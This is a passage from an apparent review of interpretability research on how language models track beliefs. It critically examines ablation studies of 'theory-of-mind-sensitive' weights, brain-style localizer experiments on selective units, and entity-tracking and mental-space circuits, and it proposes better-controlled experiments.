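The key stories also provide no evidence that the intact models used what James saw. As with the OLMo 2 scores, a model's accuracies when James missed the move and when he watched it would have to add up to more than 100%, and none of the 14 models exceeded that before the intervention. The bag stories are better evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 81.5% when Sam saw only the label and 61% when she looked inside, a total of 142.5%. The intervention reduced that total to 91%. This is the best evidence for Wu and colleagues' interpretation, although the model's average on the controls also fell by ten points.

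### Damage to other abilities

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to repeat passages of 2 to 100 tokens. Most of the damaged models did much worse, especially on longer passages. The score is the share of the original tokens that appear anywhere in the output, so it doesn't measure whether the model kept them in order. The results are therefore better evidence that the damaged models lost information about which tokens were in the passage than about where they were, although Wu and colleagues call the task contextual localization.

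Scores on MMLU fell for most models too. They fell more in business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies than in global facts and high-school mathematics, where some scores improved. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights matter most for abilities close to theory of mind. But spotting a logical fallacy requires reading the question carefully, not attributing beliefs, while answering a question about global facts depends more on what the model learned in training. The small fall in mathematics is hard to interpret without each model's starting score, because the score of a model that was already guessing could not fall much.

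### The proposed route through word order

According to Wu and colleagues, altering these weights disrupts how the model represents word order. The matrix W_QK in the attention score is a product of two matrices, W_Q and W_K. W_Q turns the vector at the reading position into a query, and W_K turns the vector at an earlier position into a key. The score is the inner product of the query and the key, which on its own does not depend on the distance between the two tokens.

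Rotary position encoding (RoPE) adds this information. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates pair m at position p by the angle

θ = p × b^(−2m/d)

where d is the number of coordinates in the head and b is a large fixed number, such as 10,000. Because both vectors rotate, their inner product depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their absolute positions. The first pair (m = 0) turns by one radian, or about 57 degrees, with every token. With 128 coordinates, the last pair turns by less than seven degrees over 1,000 tokens. The slow pairs can therefore compare a query and a key in much the same way across a whole story.

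Models with RoPE tend to have unusually large query and key values in a few slowly rotating pairs of dimensions. The weights that Wu and colleagues selected in W_Q and W_K cluster around the same pairs, and altering these weights disturbs the large values.

Many heads put most of their attention on the marker at the start of a text, which researchers call an attention sink. A head's attention proportions must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token is useful. Wu and colleagues found that the intervention widened the average angle between the queries and the marker's key from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. In their explanation, the wider angle lowers the marker's score, and some attention moves to other tokens. In one head processing the opening of *The Waste Land*, attention moved from words such as "the" and "of" to commas.

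This could well hurt performance on belief questions, because in a lookback, attention has to find one token among many, and a head that starts attending to commas may miss it. But it would also hurt performance on any other question that requires the same kind of search.

The evidence for the first token's role is also incomplete. Wu and colleagues count a sink as shifted when its attention changes by more than 0.01, which is a small change, and they measured the angles only at positions where such a shift had occurred. The keys of other tokens may matter more. They are about five times as long as the first token's key, so a smaller change in angle can have a larger effect on the score. Multiplying the average lengths by the cosine of the average angles gives these approximate scores, before scaling:

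| Key | Before the intervention | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| Other tokens | −34.5 | −25.7 |

On these figures, the scores of other tokens rose by about twice as much as the first token's score fell, though Wu and colleagues say the other tokens changed little. They could test the first token's role directly by restoring its original attention in the damaged model and checking whether the answers recover.

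Jamba-1.5-Mini doesn't use RoPE, and Wu and colleagues found no value of κ that lowered its theory-of-mind score. They conclude that it tracks beliefs by a different mechanism. That may be true, but Jamba also differs from the other models in a more basic way. Many of its layers replace attention with a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text. Jamba is also much larger, with 52 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token. It would be much better to compare two transformers that differ only in whether they were trained with RoPE.

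Jamba's results also count slightly against the alternative explanation. Even before the intervention, Jamba became much worse at repeating text as the passages got longer, yet its theory-of-mind score matched that of Llama-3-8B. A model can therefore answer questions about short stories without being good at copying long passages. The weights probably support a general ability, something like finding the relevant word in a text, which copying only partly tests.

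### Evidence that these weights handle context in general

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, replaced the largest query and key values with the average while the model read the prompt. They changed activations, whereas Wu and colleagues changed weights, but both interventions disturb the same part of the attention computation. Jin and colleagues compared tasks that depend on the prompt with questions that the model can answer from what it learned in training.

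| Task | Llama-3-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a 48-character passkey in 1,024 tokens of text | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Solve school mathematics problems | 76.9% | 4.0% | 86.6% | 16.1% |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | 95.4% | 11.0% | 96.8% | 6.5% |
| Recall facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 97.7% | 81.5% |
| Recall facts about sport | 95.0% | 74.5% | 95.0% | 74.0% |

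Replacing the smallest values instead made almost no difference. Retrieving a passkey doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, so the result supports the view that this part of the attention computation serves to retrieve information from the text. The losses on factual questions show that the effect isn't limited to such retrieval. Some of the damage must also be more general, because guessing whether a film review was positive would score about 50%, not 11%. Llama-3-8B's text on these reviews had become highly repetitive.

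Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that changing the weights also damages copying and language understanding. They suggest that the weights are more closely related to short-term memory than to long-term memory. The main disagreement is over what to call the weights. If they help the model find any word in a story, "theory-of-mind-sensitive" is accurate in the narrow sense that changing them lowers the theory-of-mind score. "Passkey-sensitive" would also be accurate if changing them made the model fail to retrieve the passkey.

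### Why damage doesn't locate a function

Removing a single weight can severely damage a model's general abilities. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a weight in an early MLP layer of Llama-7B. Setting it to zero raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08.

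The super weight produces one extremely large activation, which persists through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored this activation, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. They also found that the weight lowers the probability of common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%, but without the super weight its most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

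Removing this weight would very likely ruin a model's answers about James's keys as well. That wouldn't show that the weight stores what James believes, since nearly all of the model's output depends on it. The weights that Wu and colleagues altered affect perplexity much less, so they probably don't include any super weights. But the same argument applies to them, since a task can depend on a weight that maintains conditions many tasks need.

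Comparing a set of weights with random ones can't show that the set is specialised for theory of mind, because most small sets are harmless to remove and any harmful set would stand out. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cut Llama-3-8B's score on a four-option science test from 80.8% to 25.1% by zeroing three weights. Zeroing two of the largest weights in each of five other models had no measurable effect.

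Even if a weight is important for a skill, adjusting it may not improve that skill. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science test fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they tried this with only one random seed.

### How the finding reached the public

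Stevens Institute of Technology's press release, *Mind Readers* (2025), described language models as using "a small, specialized set of internal connections" for social reasoning. Neuroscience News listed "Sparse Circuits" among its key facts, and Digital Watch's *Language models mimic human belief reasoning* described a specialised internal circuit. In *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, Petrova (2025) wrote that the ability "originates from" these parameters, though she also reported the wider damage.

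Wu and colleagues didn't trace a circuit. They didn't test whether the selected weights could produce the right answers without the others. Those weights almost certainly couldn't, since each one acts on activations that the rest of the model computes. For the same reason, the finding gives little support to the hope, which two of the researchers expressed in the press release, of saving energy by activating only the parameters responsible for a task.

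One of the researchers, Denghui Zhang, was more cautious in the same release, saying that models make social inferences using patterns for tracking word positions and relationships. This is close to the alternative explanation. Petrova likewise reports, as a limitation, that an apparently sophisticated social skill may come from more basic mechanisms for language and context.

### An experiment that would decide

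To find out whether any weights are specific to beliefs, researchers need a comparison that matches the belief questions in everything except the belief. They could use the same stories with two endings:

- Belief: "James will look for the keys in the"
- Past: "At the start of the story, the keys were in the"

If James misses the move, the answer to both the belief question and the question about the past is "drawer", and the model has to ignore the keys' present location to answer either one. If he watches the move, the answer to the belief question becomes "cabinet" and the answer about the past stays "drawer". The model would need high accuracy on all four combinations of story and question before any intervention.

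The researchers would then select two equal-sized sets of weights. The belief set would contain weights with high sensitivity scores on belief questions but not on questions about the past, and the past set would contain weights with the opposite pattern. If few weights met these criteria, that would suggest the two kinds of question rely on the same weights. Otherwise, the researchers would alter each set in turn and measure the fall in accuracy on new stories with different wording. They would have to choose κ beforehand using separate stories, and both interventions should raise perplexity by about the same amount.

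Altering the belief set alone wouldn't be enough, because belief questions may be more fragile and suffer more from any damage. A score that uses both sets removes this problem:

D = [B(belief) − B(past)] − [P(belief) − P(past)]

Here B(past) is the fall in accuracy on questions about the past after altering the belief set, P(past) is the same after altering the past set, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering the belief set costs 25 points on belief questions and 5 on questions about the past, while altering the past set costs 6 and 22. Then

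D = (25 − 5) − (6 − 22) = 36

and each kind of question depends on some weights that the other can do without. If both interventions cost 20 points on belief questions and 10 on questions about the past, D is zero, and the belief questions are simply more fragile.

Altering a third set of weights, chosen for their sensitivity when the model copies text, would test the alternative explanation directly. If this damaged the answers about James as much as altering Wu and colleagues' original set did, there would be no reason to call the original set a theory-of-mind pattern.

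## Do language models have units that respond selectively to mental states?

Some units (single coordinates of an activation vector) respond differently when a model reads about beliefs than when it reads comparable stories without them, and the difference also appears with new stories. There is much less evidence that models use these units to work out what a character believes. Across 20 models, disabling the selective units lowered theory-of-mind scores only slightly more than disabling unselective ones. The best evidence for individual small models comes from one benchmark, on which four of ten models showed an effect.

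### A method from brain imaging

The brain regions involved in a task vary slightly in location from person to person, so neuroscientists locate them separately in each person. In a contrast called a localizer, participants read two kinds of text in a scanner, and researchers pick out the regions that respond more strongly to one kind. For theory of mind, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher used stories about false beliefs in 2003, with controls that included stories about outdated photographs. In 2011, David Dodell-Feder and colleagues published a short version with ten stories of each kind. It targets regions where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain, and regions along the midline.

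Applied to a language model, the method has four steps.

1. The model reads the stories, and the researchers record the residual stream after every layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates has 131,072 units.
2. They give each unit a score for how much more active it is on belief stories.
3. They keep the highest-scoring units, usually 1%.
4. They set those units to zero, test the model on theory-of-mind questions, and repeat the test with an equal number of control units.

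The score is the statistic from Welch's t-test,

t = (mean_B − mean_C) / √(S_B²/n_B + S_C²/n_C)

where B stands for belief stories, C for control stories, S² for the variance of the unit's activation and n for the number of stories. A positive t means that the unit is more active on belief stories, and a negative t means that it is more active on the controls. As with the sensitive weights in the previous section, the researchers set the 1% themselves, so it is no evidence of sparseness.

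### Why the control stories are about photographs

Suppose somebody photographs a blue cup, and Ben then repaints it red. The correct completion of "In the photograph the cup is" is "blue", as it is for "Anna thinks the cup is" if Anna missed the repainting. Both require the model to ignore the cup's present colour and name an earlier one. A unit that responds to any conflict between an old state and a new one should be equally active on both stories and get a score near zero. That unit would look like a belief unit if the control were an ordinary description of a cup.

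The photograph stories leave other differences uncontrolled. In Dodell-Feder's set, the belief stories are about people and the photograph stories have no human agents, so a unit can score highly by responding to names, pronouns or verbs such as "thinks". A person's belief can also change when they see where an object is, whereas a photograph stays the same. The contrast includes no true-belief stories, so it can't show whether a unit's response depends on what a character saw.

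A more basic limitation is that the score compares kinds of story and ignores what the character believes. If a unit's activation is high when Anna thinks the cup is blue and low when she thinks it is red, that difference would average out over stories with different contents. The method is suited to finding units that respond to stories about somebody's mind, but it would probably miss units that represent what that person believes.

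### The first search in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, first tried the method on language, comparing 240 sentences with 240 strings of made-up words. When they set the 1% most selective units to zero, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they zeroed random units instead. Across ten models, zeroing the most selective 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while zeroing random units made little difference.

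For theory of mind, AlKhamissi and colleagues used the ten belief stories and ten photograph stories, and averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens in a story. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ToMi, the set of formulaic stories about moved objects. In four of the models, removing the selective units hurt performance more than removing random ones. The four included Mistral-7B-Instruct but not Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. The team describes the findings as inconsistent across models. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), an announcement by the university where most of the team works, makes the stronger claim that an analysis of 18 models found units mirroring the brain's theory-of-mind network.

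Even in the four successful models, a larger drop on false-belief questions could mean that the damage pushed answers towards the object's present location. AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can still reason about other minds, whereas a model without its language units can't understand any question.

### A follow-up with stricter comparisons

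Two members of the same team contributed to a larger evaluation, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). It covered 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The vision-language models were tested only on mathematics, so the theory-of-mind results come from the 11 language models, seven of which are small. The researchers used the same belief and photograph stories and again set 1% of the units to zero, but compared the result with 15 random draws of units and with the "bottom" units, those with the lowest scores.

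On false-belief questions from ToMi, OpenToM and FANToM, removing the selective units did not lower accuracy significantly more than the controls did. Jamaa and colleagues also ran a localizer for demanding mental work, which compares hard sums with easy ones. Removing the units it selected hurt performance on all three sets more than removing the units selected with belief stories. If the belief stories had picked out units specific to minds, removing those units should have hurt performance more.

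However, the bottom units are a poor control. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated, but the lowest values of t are negative, so these are the units that respond most strongly to the photograph stories. In the mathematics localizer, they are the units most active on easy sums, which makes it less surprising that removing them lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than removing the "hard" units did. The comparisons with random units and between the two localizers don't have this problem.

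Ten stories of each kind may also be too few to rank 131,072 units. Suppose a unit's average activation is truly one standard deviation higher on belief stories. Its expected score is then about

1 / √(1/10 + 1/10) = 2.2

with ten stories of each kind and 7.1 with a hundred. But if no unit distinguished the stories at all, chance alone would give 1% of them a score above roughly 2.55. With ten stories, then, a useful unit can easily rank below thousands of lucky ones. The arithmetic localizer used 100 problems of each kind, so its selection was probably more reliable, and this may be part of the reason its units mattered more.

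### More stories and several localizers

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed the shortage of stories by using GPT-5 to write 1,400 new items modelled on material from brain-imaging studies, with 100 for each of 14 conditions. They wanted to know whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. That could reflect general ability, so they turned to ablation.

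Their items form four localizers:

- **LatentBeliefs** compares stories about false beliefs and desires with stories about outdated records, people's appearance or habits, other things, and mechanical causes.
- **CommunicativeIntent** compares deceptive and ironic remarks with literal and meaningless ones.
- **GameBeliefs** uses one story about an economic game with two questions, for instance why a player thinks he got a low offer and how much money he will have.
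- **MoralIntent** compares knowingly harming someone with an accident that harms the person who caused it.

A fifth localizer pools all the items, and three more use a stricter rule meant to keep only units that respond in every comparison between conditions. When the team selected units with 90% of the items and tested them on the rest, those units were usually still selective, though less often under the stricter rule. This is good evidence that the units respond reliably to something that distinguishes the two kinds of text.

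The ablation experiments covered 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The team predicted that removing the selected units would lower scores on theory of mind and pragmatics, and that both drops would be larger than those from removing control units, which were the units with t closest to zero. They also predicted that scores on two general language benchmarks would not fall, and that pragmatics scores would fall more than scores on these benchmarks. The table shows the estimated effects, where a positive number is a loss. An asterisk means the 95% interval clearly includes zero.

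| Localizer | Loss on theory of mind | Loss beyond control, theory of mind | Loss beyond control, pragmatics | Loss on general language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average over all eight* | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13* |
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20* |
| LatentBeliefs, stricter rule | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18* |
| All items pooled | 0.22 | −0.05* | 0.05* | 0.10* |
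| MoralIntent | 0.19 | −0.11* | −0.08* | 0.08* |
| CommunicativeIntent | 0.14 | −0.05* | −0.05* | 0.03* |

These are regression coefficients, not percentage points. If they are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for this kind of regression, an effect of 0.25 would lower a model's accuracy from 60% to about 54%, and an effect of 0.06 would lower it to about 58.5%. Roughly three quarters of the average damage therefore also occurs when the researchers remove units that don't distinguish the stories.

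The prediction about general language passed only in a weak sense, because its interval (−0.10 to 0.35) is compatible with both no loss and a loss larger than the one on theory of mind. The data did not support the prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than general language (estimate 0.17, interval −0.07 to 0.41). Tsvilodub and colleagues call their overall evidence suggestive, which seems right for the overlap between theory of mind and pragmatics, but it isn't evidence that the units are specific to either.

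Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. In 13 of the models, they measured entity tracking, here the ability to say which object is in which box. For most localizers, removing the selected units impaired entity tracking more than it impaired anything else they tested, although the task involves no characters.

GameBeliefs, the localizer with the largest effect, asks two questions about the same story, so a unit can't score highly just because one text mentions people. But the team recorded activations at the last token before the answer. If one question calls for a sum of money and the other for an explanation of somebody's behaviour, the localizer may select units that prepare the model to produce a number or a clause. The loss on general language is consistent with this. A better-controlled pair would share both the story and the answer, but none of these studies used one.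 For example, if Anna photographs a blue cup and leaves before someone repaints it, "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In Anna's photograph the cup is" should both continue with "blue".

### Why the two evaluations disagree

Jamaa and colleagues found no significant effect of the selected units, while Tsvilodub and colleagues found a significant one. The two experiments differ in almost every important respect.

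| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items per condition | 10 for theory of mind | 100 |
| Activations | averaged over the text | last token before the answer |
| Selected units | highest t | t furthest from zero, in either direction |
| Control units | lowest t, or random | t closest to zero |
| Tests of theory of mind | false-belief questions | beliefs, emotions and social situations |
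| Answer | the model writes a letter | the most probable of the full answers |
| Analysis | t-tests across 11 models | one regression across 20 models |

The number of stories is the most natural explanation but can't be the only one, because the localizer that pooled all 1,400 items did no more damage to theory of mind than its control. This doesn't show that the larger set was useless, since pooling beliefs with irony and moral judgement may have weakened the contrast.

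Tsvilodub and colleagues ranked units by the absolute value of t, so their "theory-of-mind" set can include units that respond more to the control stories. Jamaa and colleagues would have put those units in the bottom set, as a control. If units at both extremes affect the model's behavior, comparing one extreme with the other will show little, while comparing both with the middle will show an effect. Ignoring the sign also weakens the stricter rule, which uses a unit's lowest t over all the comparisons. As written, the rule could select a unit with scores of 5, 4 and −8 because −8 has a large absolute value, even though the unit does not respond consistently.

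Units with t near zero aren't necessarily harmless either. Some may hold a large, nearly constant value that the model needs for every text, like the neurons Yavuz found. The effect of the control units (the first column of the table minus the second) ranges from 0.07 for LatentBeliefs to 0.30 for MoralIntent, so part of the variation between localizers comes from the control sets. Repeated random draws, as in Jamaa and colleagues' study, would show how much.

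The answer format could also matter, because a damaged model may still give the right answer a higher probability but fail to match that answer to its letter, which would add the same kind of error after every ablation. The regression combines many datasets and eight localizers, so it can detect an average difference of 1.5 points that a t-test on eleven models would probably miss. On this reading, the two results are compatible, because the effect of the selected units beyond that of controls is small on average but larger for a few localizers.

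Tsvilodub and colleagues leave one result from the earlier evaluation unanswered. They did not remove units chosen with an arithmetic localizer, so nobody knows whether their better-chosen belief units matter more for theory of mind than those units do.

### Selecting units by their effect on answers

A unit can respond to belief stories without affecting the answer, so it may be better to select units by their effects. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using attribution patching on six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, all larger than the small models discussed here. They ranked MLP neurons on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task pairs questions whose answers differ, such as how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. They then took the top 0.1%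 of neurons for one task and, while the model answered a question from a different task, replaced those neurons' values with the ones they had on the other question in that pair.

If the social tasks share neurons that the other tasks don't need, the damage should be greatest within the social group. Accuracy fell by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks outside the group, a difference in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.074). For language neurons, accuracy fell by 20.4 points within the language group and 0.5 points outside it. The social tasks did share significantly more of their top neurons with one another (8.6%) than with other tasks (3.0%).

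Five of the nine social tasks concern emotions or norms, and none is a story about an object that moves while somebody is away. The belief task asks whether Ali believes or doubts that a candle is in the bakery after he sees it inside or outside. So the study provides some evidence that social skills are loosely grouped in large models, but little evidence about false beliefs.

It swaps in values from real inputs, whereas the localizer studies all set units to zero. Han and colleagues point out that zero can lie outside a unit's normal range. Applying this kind of swap to belief and photograph stories in a seven-billion-parameter model would take fairly little compute.

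### What holds for individual small models

The claim that a particular small model has units selective for theory of mind rests on AlKhamissi and colleagues' positive results in four of ten models. Each result depends on 20 localizer stories, one benchmark and three random control sets. Jamaa and colleagues' negative result applies to 11 models as a group, so it doesn't rule out an effect in any one of them.

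Tsvilodub and colleagues' positive result is also an average over 20 models, 12 of which have 13 billion parameters or fewer. The effects did not differ reliably with size, but the intervals for that comparison are wide. Five of the six predictions held in the pooled data, but not all five held in every model. The regression has no terms for individual models, so it can't show how many of the 12 smaller models follow the average. Neither of the later teams ran a belief localizer on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the small model that AlKhamissi and colleagues give as their example of success.

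## Is belief tracking separate from tracking objects and events?

When Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the units that responded to stories about minds, performance usually fell most on questions about which object was in which box. One explanation, the domain-general hypothesis, is that language models have no separate machinery for beliefs. A model would complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with the same parts it uses to match any item to its properties and to keep outdated information separate from present facts, whether or not anyone believes that information.

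The evidence favours this hypothesis for the later part of the task, when the model retrieves a belief already established in the story. Much less is known about the earlier part, when the model infers Anna's belief from what she saw.

### Replacing Anna with something that has no mind

The obvious test keeps the story but replaces Anna with a photograph, a map or a novel. These resemble a belief in different ways, so they don't all test the same thing.

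| What gives the colour | Starts from the real cup | Follows later changes | Can be wrong about the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's belief | yes | if she learns of them | yes |
| A photograph | yes | no | no |
| A camera that takes a picture every minute | yes | while it is on | no |
| A map or label | yes | if somebody corrects it | yes |
| A novel | no | no | no |

If Ben repaints a blue cup, a label that reads "blue cup" becomes wrong, but an earlier photograph of the cup doesn't, because it only shows how the cup looked at the time.

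If the domain-general hypothesis is right, disabling the components that produce the model's answer about Anna should do similar damage when a camera or a label replaces her in the story. An activation copied from a story about a camera should also work in a story about Anna. If models instead have machinery specific to minds, some component or connection should matter only in stories about Anna.

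An intermediate view is that models retrieve beliefs and records in the same way but use a special process to work out what a person has seen. The camera example can test this view because the model has to work out whether the camera was still on when Ben repainted the cup. A photograph is unsuitable because later events don't affect it. Fiction is the loosest comparison, because a component that handles both beliefs and novels may handle any value that the text sets apart from reality.

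### Heads that respond to photographs as well as beliefs

The most direct comparison so far is Sahin's (2026) Dartmouth undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. It studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with sets of matched prompts that varied the agent's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. This matters because the belief and the answer are the same word in an ordinary false-belief question, so an attention head that seems to track the belief may only be helping to produce the answer.

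Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an initial representation differs from the current state of the world. Intervening on these heads affected the answers both when the representation was a person's belief and when it was a photograph, with no agent in the prompt. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer, and the model combined the two groups. Sahin concludes that models may solve classic false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting that a representation no longer matches reality.

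The result fits the domain-general hypothesis well, but it comes from a single model and nobody appears to have repeated it. Other heads could still matter only for beliefs, since the result shows only that one group is shared. Sahin also takes the findings as evidence against memorisation. The photograph comparison alone would be weak evidence against it, because psychologists have used photograph stories for decades and these probably appear in training text too.

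Detecting a divergence isn't always enough to answer the question, either. In a story with two colours, a model that detects that Anna's belief is out of date can name the colour the cup no longer has. But if the cup goes from blue to red to green and Anna leaves while it is red, the model also has to choose between "blue" and "red". To do that, it has to link Anna to the moment she left, and making that link could still involve a process specific to minds.

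### How models keep track of boxes

Research on entity tracking shows what models can do when a story involves no one's beliefs. In the usual task, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023, a model reads a description of what several boxes contain and must say what is in one of them. In 2024, a year before the lookback study, Nikhil Prakash and others traced a circuit for the version in which nothing moves. The circuit passes the correct object's position along a chain of attention heads. This chain is much like the one Tang and colleagues later traced in CodeLlama-13B, and the circuit also resembles the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B.

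A belief story also needs a change, and two studies from 2026 added one. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used stories in which Box R contains the rabbit, Box S contains the sock, Box T contains the toy, and then somebody swaps the items in R and S. The model should answer "sock" when asked what Box R contains. It could update its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original records and apply the swap only when it has to answer.

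Oh and Demberg's patching experiments support the second possibility. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated record for Box R. Patching activations at the end of the swap sentence also had less effect than patching them just before the answer.

They then used path patching to find the heads involved and replaced the output of all other heads with its average.

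| Model | Full model | Circuit only | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

The scores are the fraction of cases in which the model preferred the right object to the other candidates, so guessing among three objects would give 0.33. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 heads preserve most of the accuracy but much less of the model's confidence. The right object's average logit margin fell from 8.87 to 2.76, or 31% of its original value. As with GPT-2's circuit, how complete the circuit looks depends heavily on the measure used.

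One group of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B works like the pointer in a lookback. Oh and Demberg took these heads' attention pattern from a run in which the right answer was the first object in the text, and copied it into a run on the test story. This raised the logit of the test story's first object, the rabbit, by 6.79, but raised the logit of the first run's answer by only 0.26. The heads had therefore passed on the position of the answer rather than the answer itself.

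Oh and Demberg also changed the code in these heads' queries to point to another box. The code that received the most attention switched in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Changing the keys to match largely cancelled this effect, reducing the figure to 12%, as expected if the heads use a lookback. The Llama models did not show the same cancellation, so they may match boxes to objects somewhat differently. No one has yet published this kind of evidence about the attention used to track beliefs.

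Tang and colleagues also found that models don't keep a running record of where each object is. In CodeLlama-13B, probes on the last token identified whether an object was in the box the question asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes that predicted which box each object was in scored below 30% on the objects in the story. The model seems to retrieve information about one box when it processes the question, rather than maintain a list of what is in all seven.

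### What this would mean for false beliefs

If a model replaced "blue" with "red" as soon as Ben repainted the cup, it would need a separate copy of the old colour to track Anna's belief. But if it leaves both colours in the text, the old one remains available. The model would apply the repainting when asked the cup's colour, but not when asked what colour Anna thinks it is. Tracking a false belief would then mean choosing which changes to apply. This is a hypothesis, since neither study includes characters with beliefs, but the box experiments suggest a way to test it.

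Tang and colleagues found that when a text mentions the removal of an object, the model marks the object as removed but doesn't reliably take into account which box it came from. This usually works, because each object in the standard task is in only one box. It fails if the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the hat is in Box 3. Asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat in 84% of such stories, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark in CodeLlama restored the hat to its answer in 66% of the failures.

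Suppose that Ben takes the hat out of Box 3 while Anna is away. The correct completion of "Anna thinks Box 3 contains the" is still "hat". If the model uses the same mechanism to track beliefs and objects, the mark should suppress "hat" here too, and a model that passes the usual stories about moved objects should do worse on stories about removed ones. Erasing the mark should correct the answer about Anna. Such a specific error would be hard to explain if the model kept a separate record of her beliefs.

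### One router for beliefs, paintings and yesterday

Steele and colleagues make a broader claim in their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. The title comes from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, who argued that phrases such as "in the painting", "Anna believes" and "yesterday" all open a context, or mental space, in which an object can have different properties. Theories of meaning in formal logic usually treat these phrases separately because they support different inferences.

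In a typical item, the text describes a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting, and ends with "Consider the cup." The team trained an eight-dimensional subspace at the last token to control the answer for one kind of context, then tested it on the others. In the scores below, 0 means the subspace did no better than a random one, and 1 means it did as well as on the kind of context it was trained on.

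| Model | Transfer to other contexts | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count a score of 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, two of them narrowly. Transfer between beliefs and hypothetical situations was slightly better than the average for unrelated contexts, so beliefs were not a special case. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well. A subspace trained on the past also controlled statements about the future, which were not used in its training.

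These results show that something is shared, but calling it "one router" may be too strong. Each story contains only two colours, one real and one not, so a subspace that selects the colour that isn't real would transfer perfectly between beliefs, paintings and yesterday without representing any of them.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the distinction matters. The team tested Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models on stories about what a character believes now and what the character used to believe. These stories contain two unreal colours, so a model can't find the right one just by avoiding the real one. The models used separate routers for the two beliefs, and each set completely controlled its own answer and had no effect on the other. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the routers for, say, a belief and a painting are also separate.

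The copied subspace may also carry a colour instead of a choice of context. In Qwen2.5-3B, the team copied it at layer 34 of 36, just after the layers in which attention heads write the colours to the output. If the subspace carries the donor's colour, that colour would transfer between any two contexts. The team ran a control in which the donor's colour differed from the one in the test story, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of answers. But the control they describe covers only paintings in Qwen models, so it doesn't show the same for other contexts or for the other two model families.

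Pythia-2.8b is the most puzzling case because it has the highest transfer score, yet it failed the visibility test by repeating the last colour mentioned. The transfer experiment states every belief explicitly ("Anna believes the cup is green"), so the result shows how models separate a stated belief from reality, but not how they infer one.

Contexts that share directions can still use different heads. In all three models, none of the eight heads that contributed most to answers about paintings were among the eight that contributed most to answers about reality. The top heads for different unreal contexts overlapped only partly, and the amount of overlap varied by model.

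### Could one step still be specific to minds?

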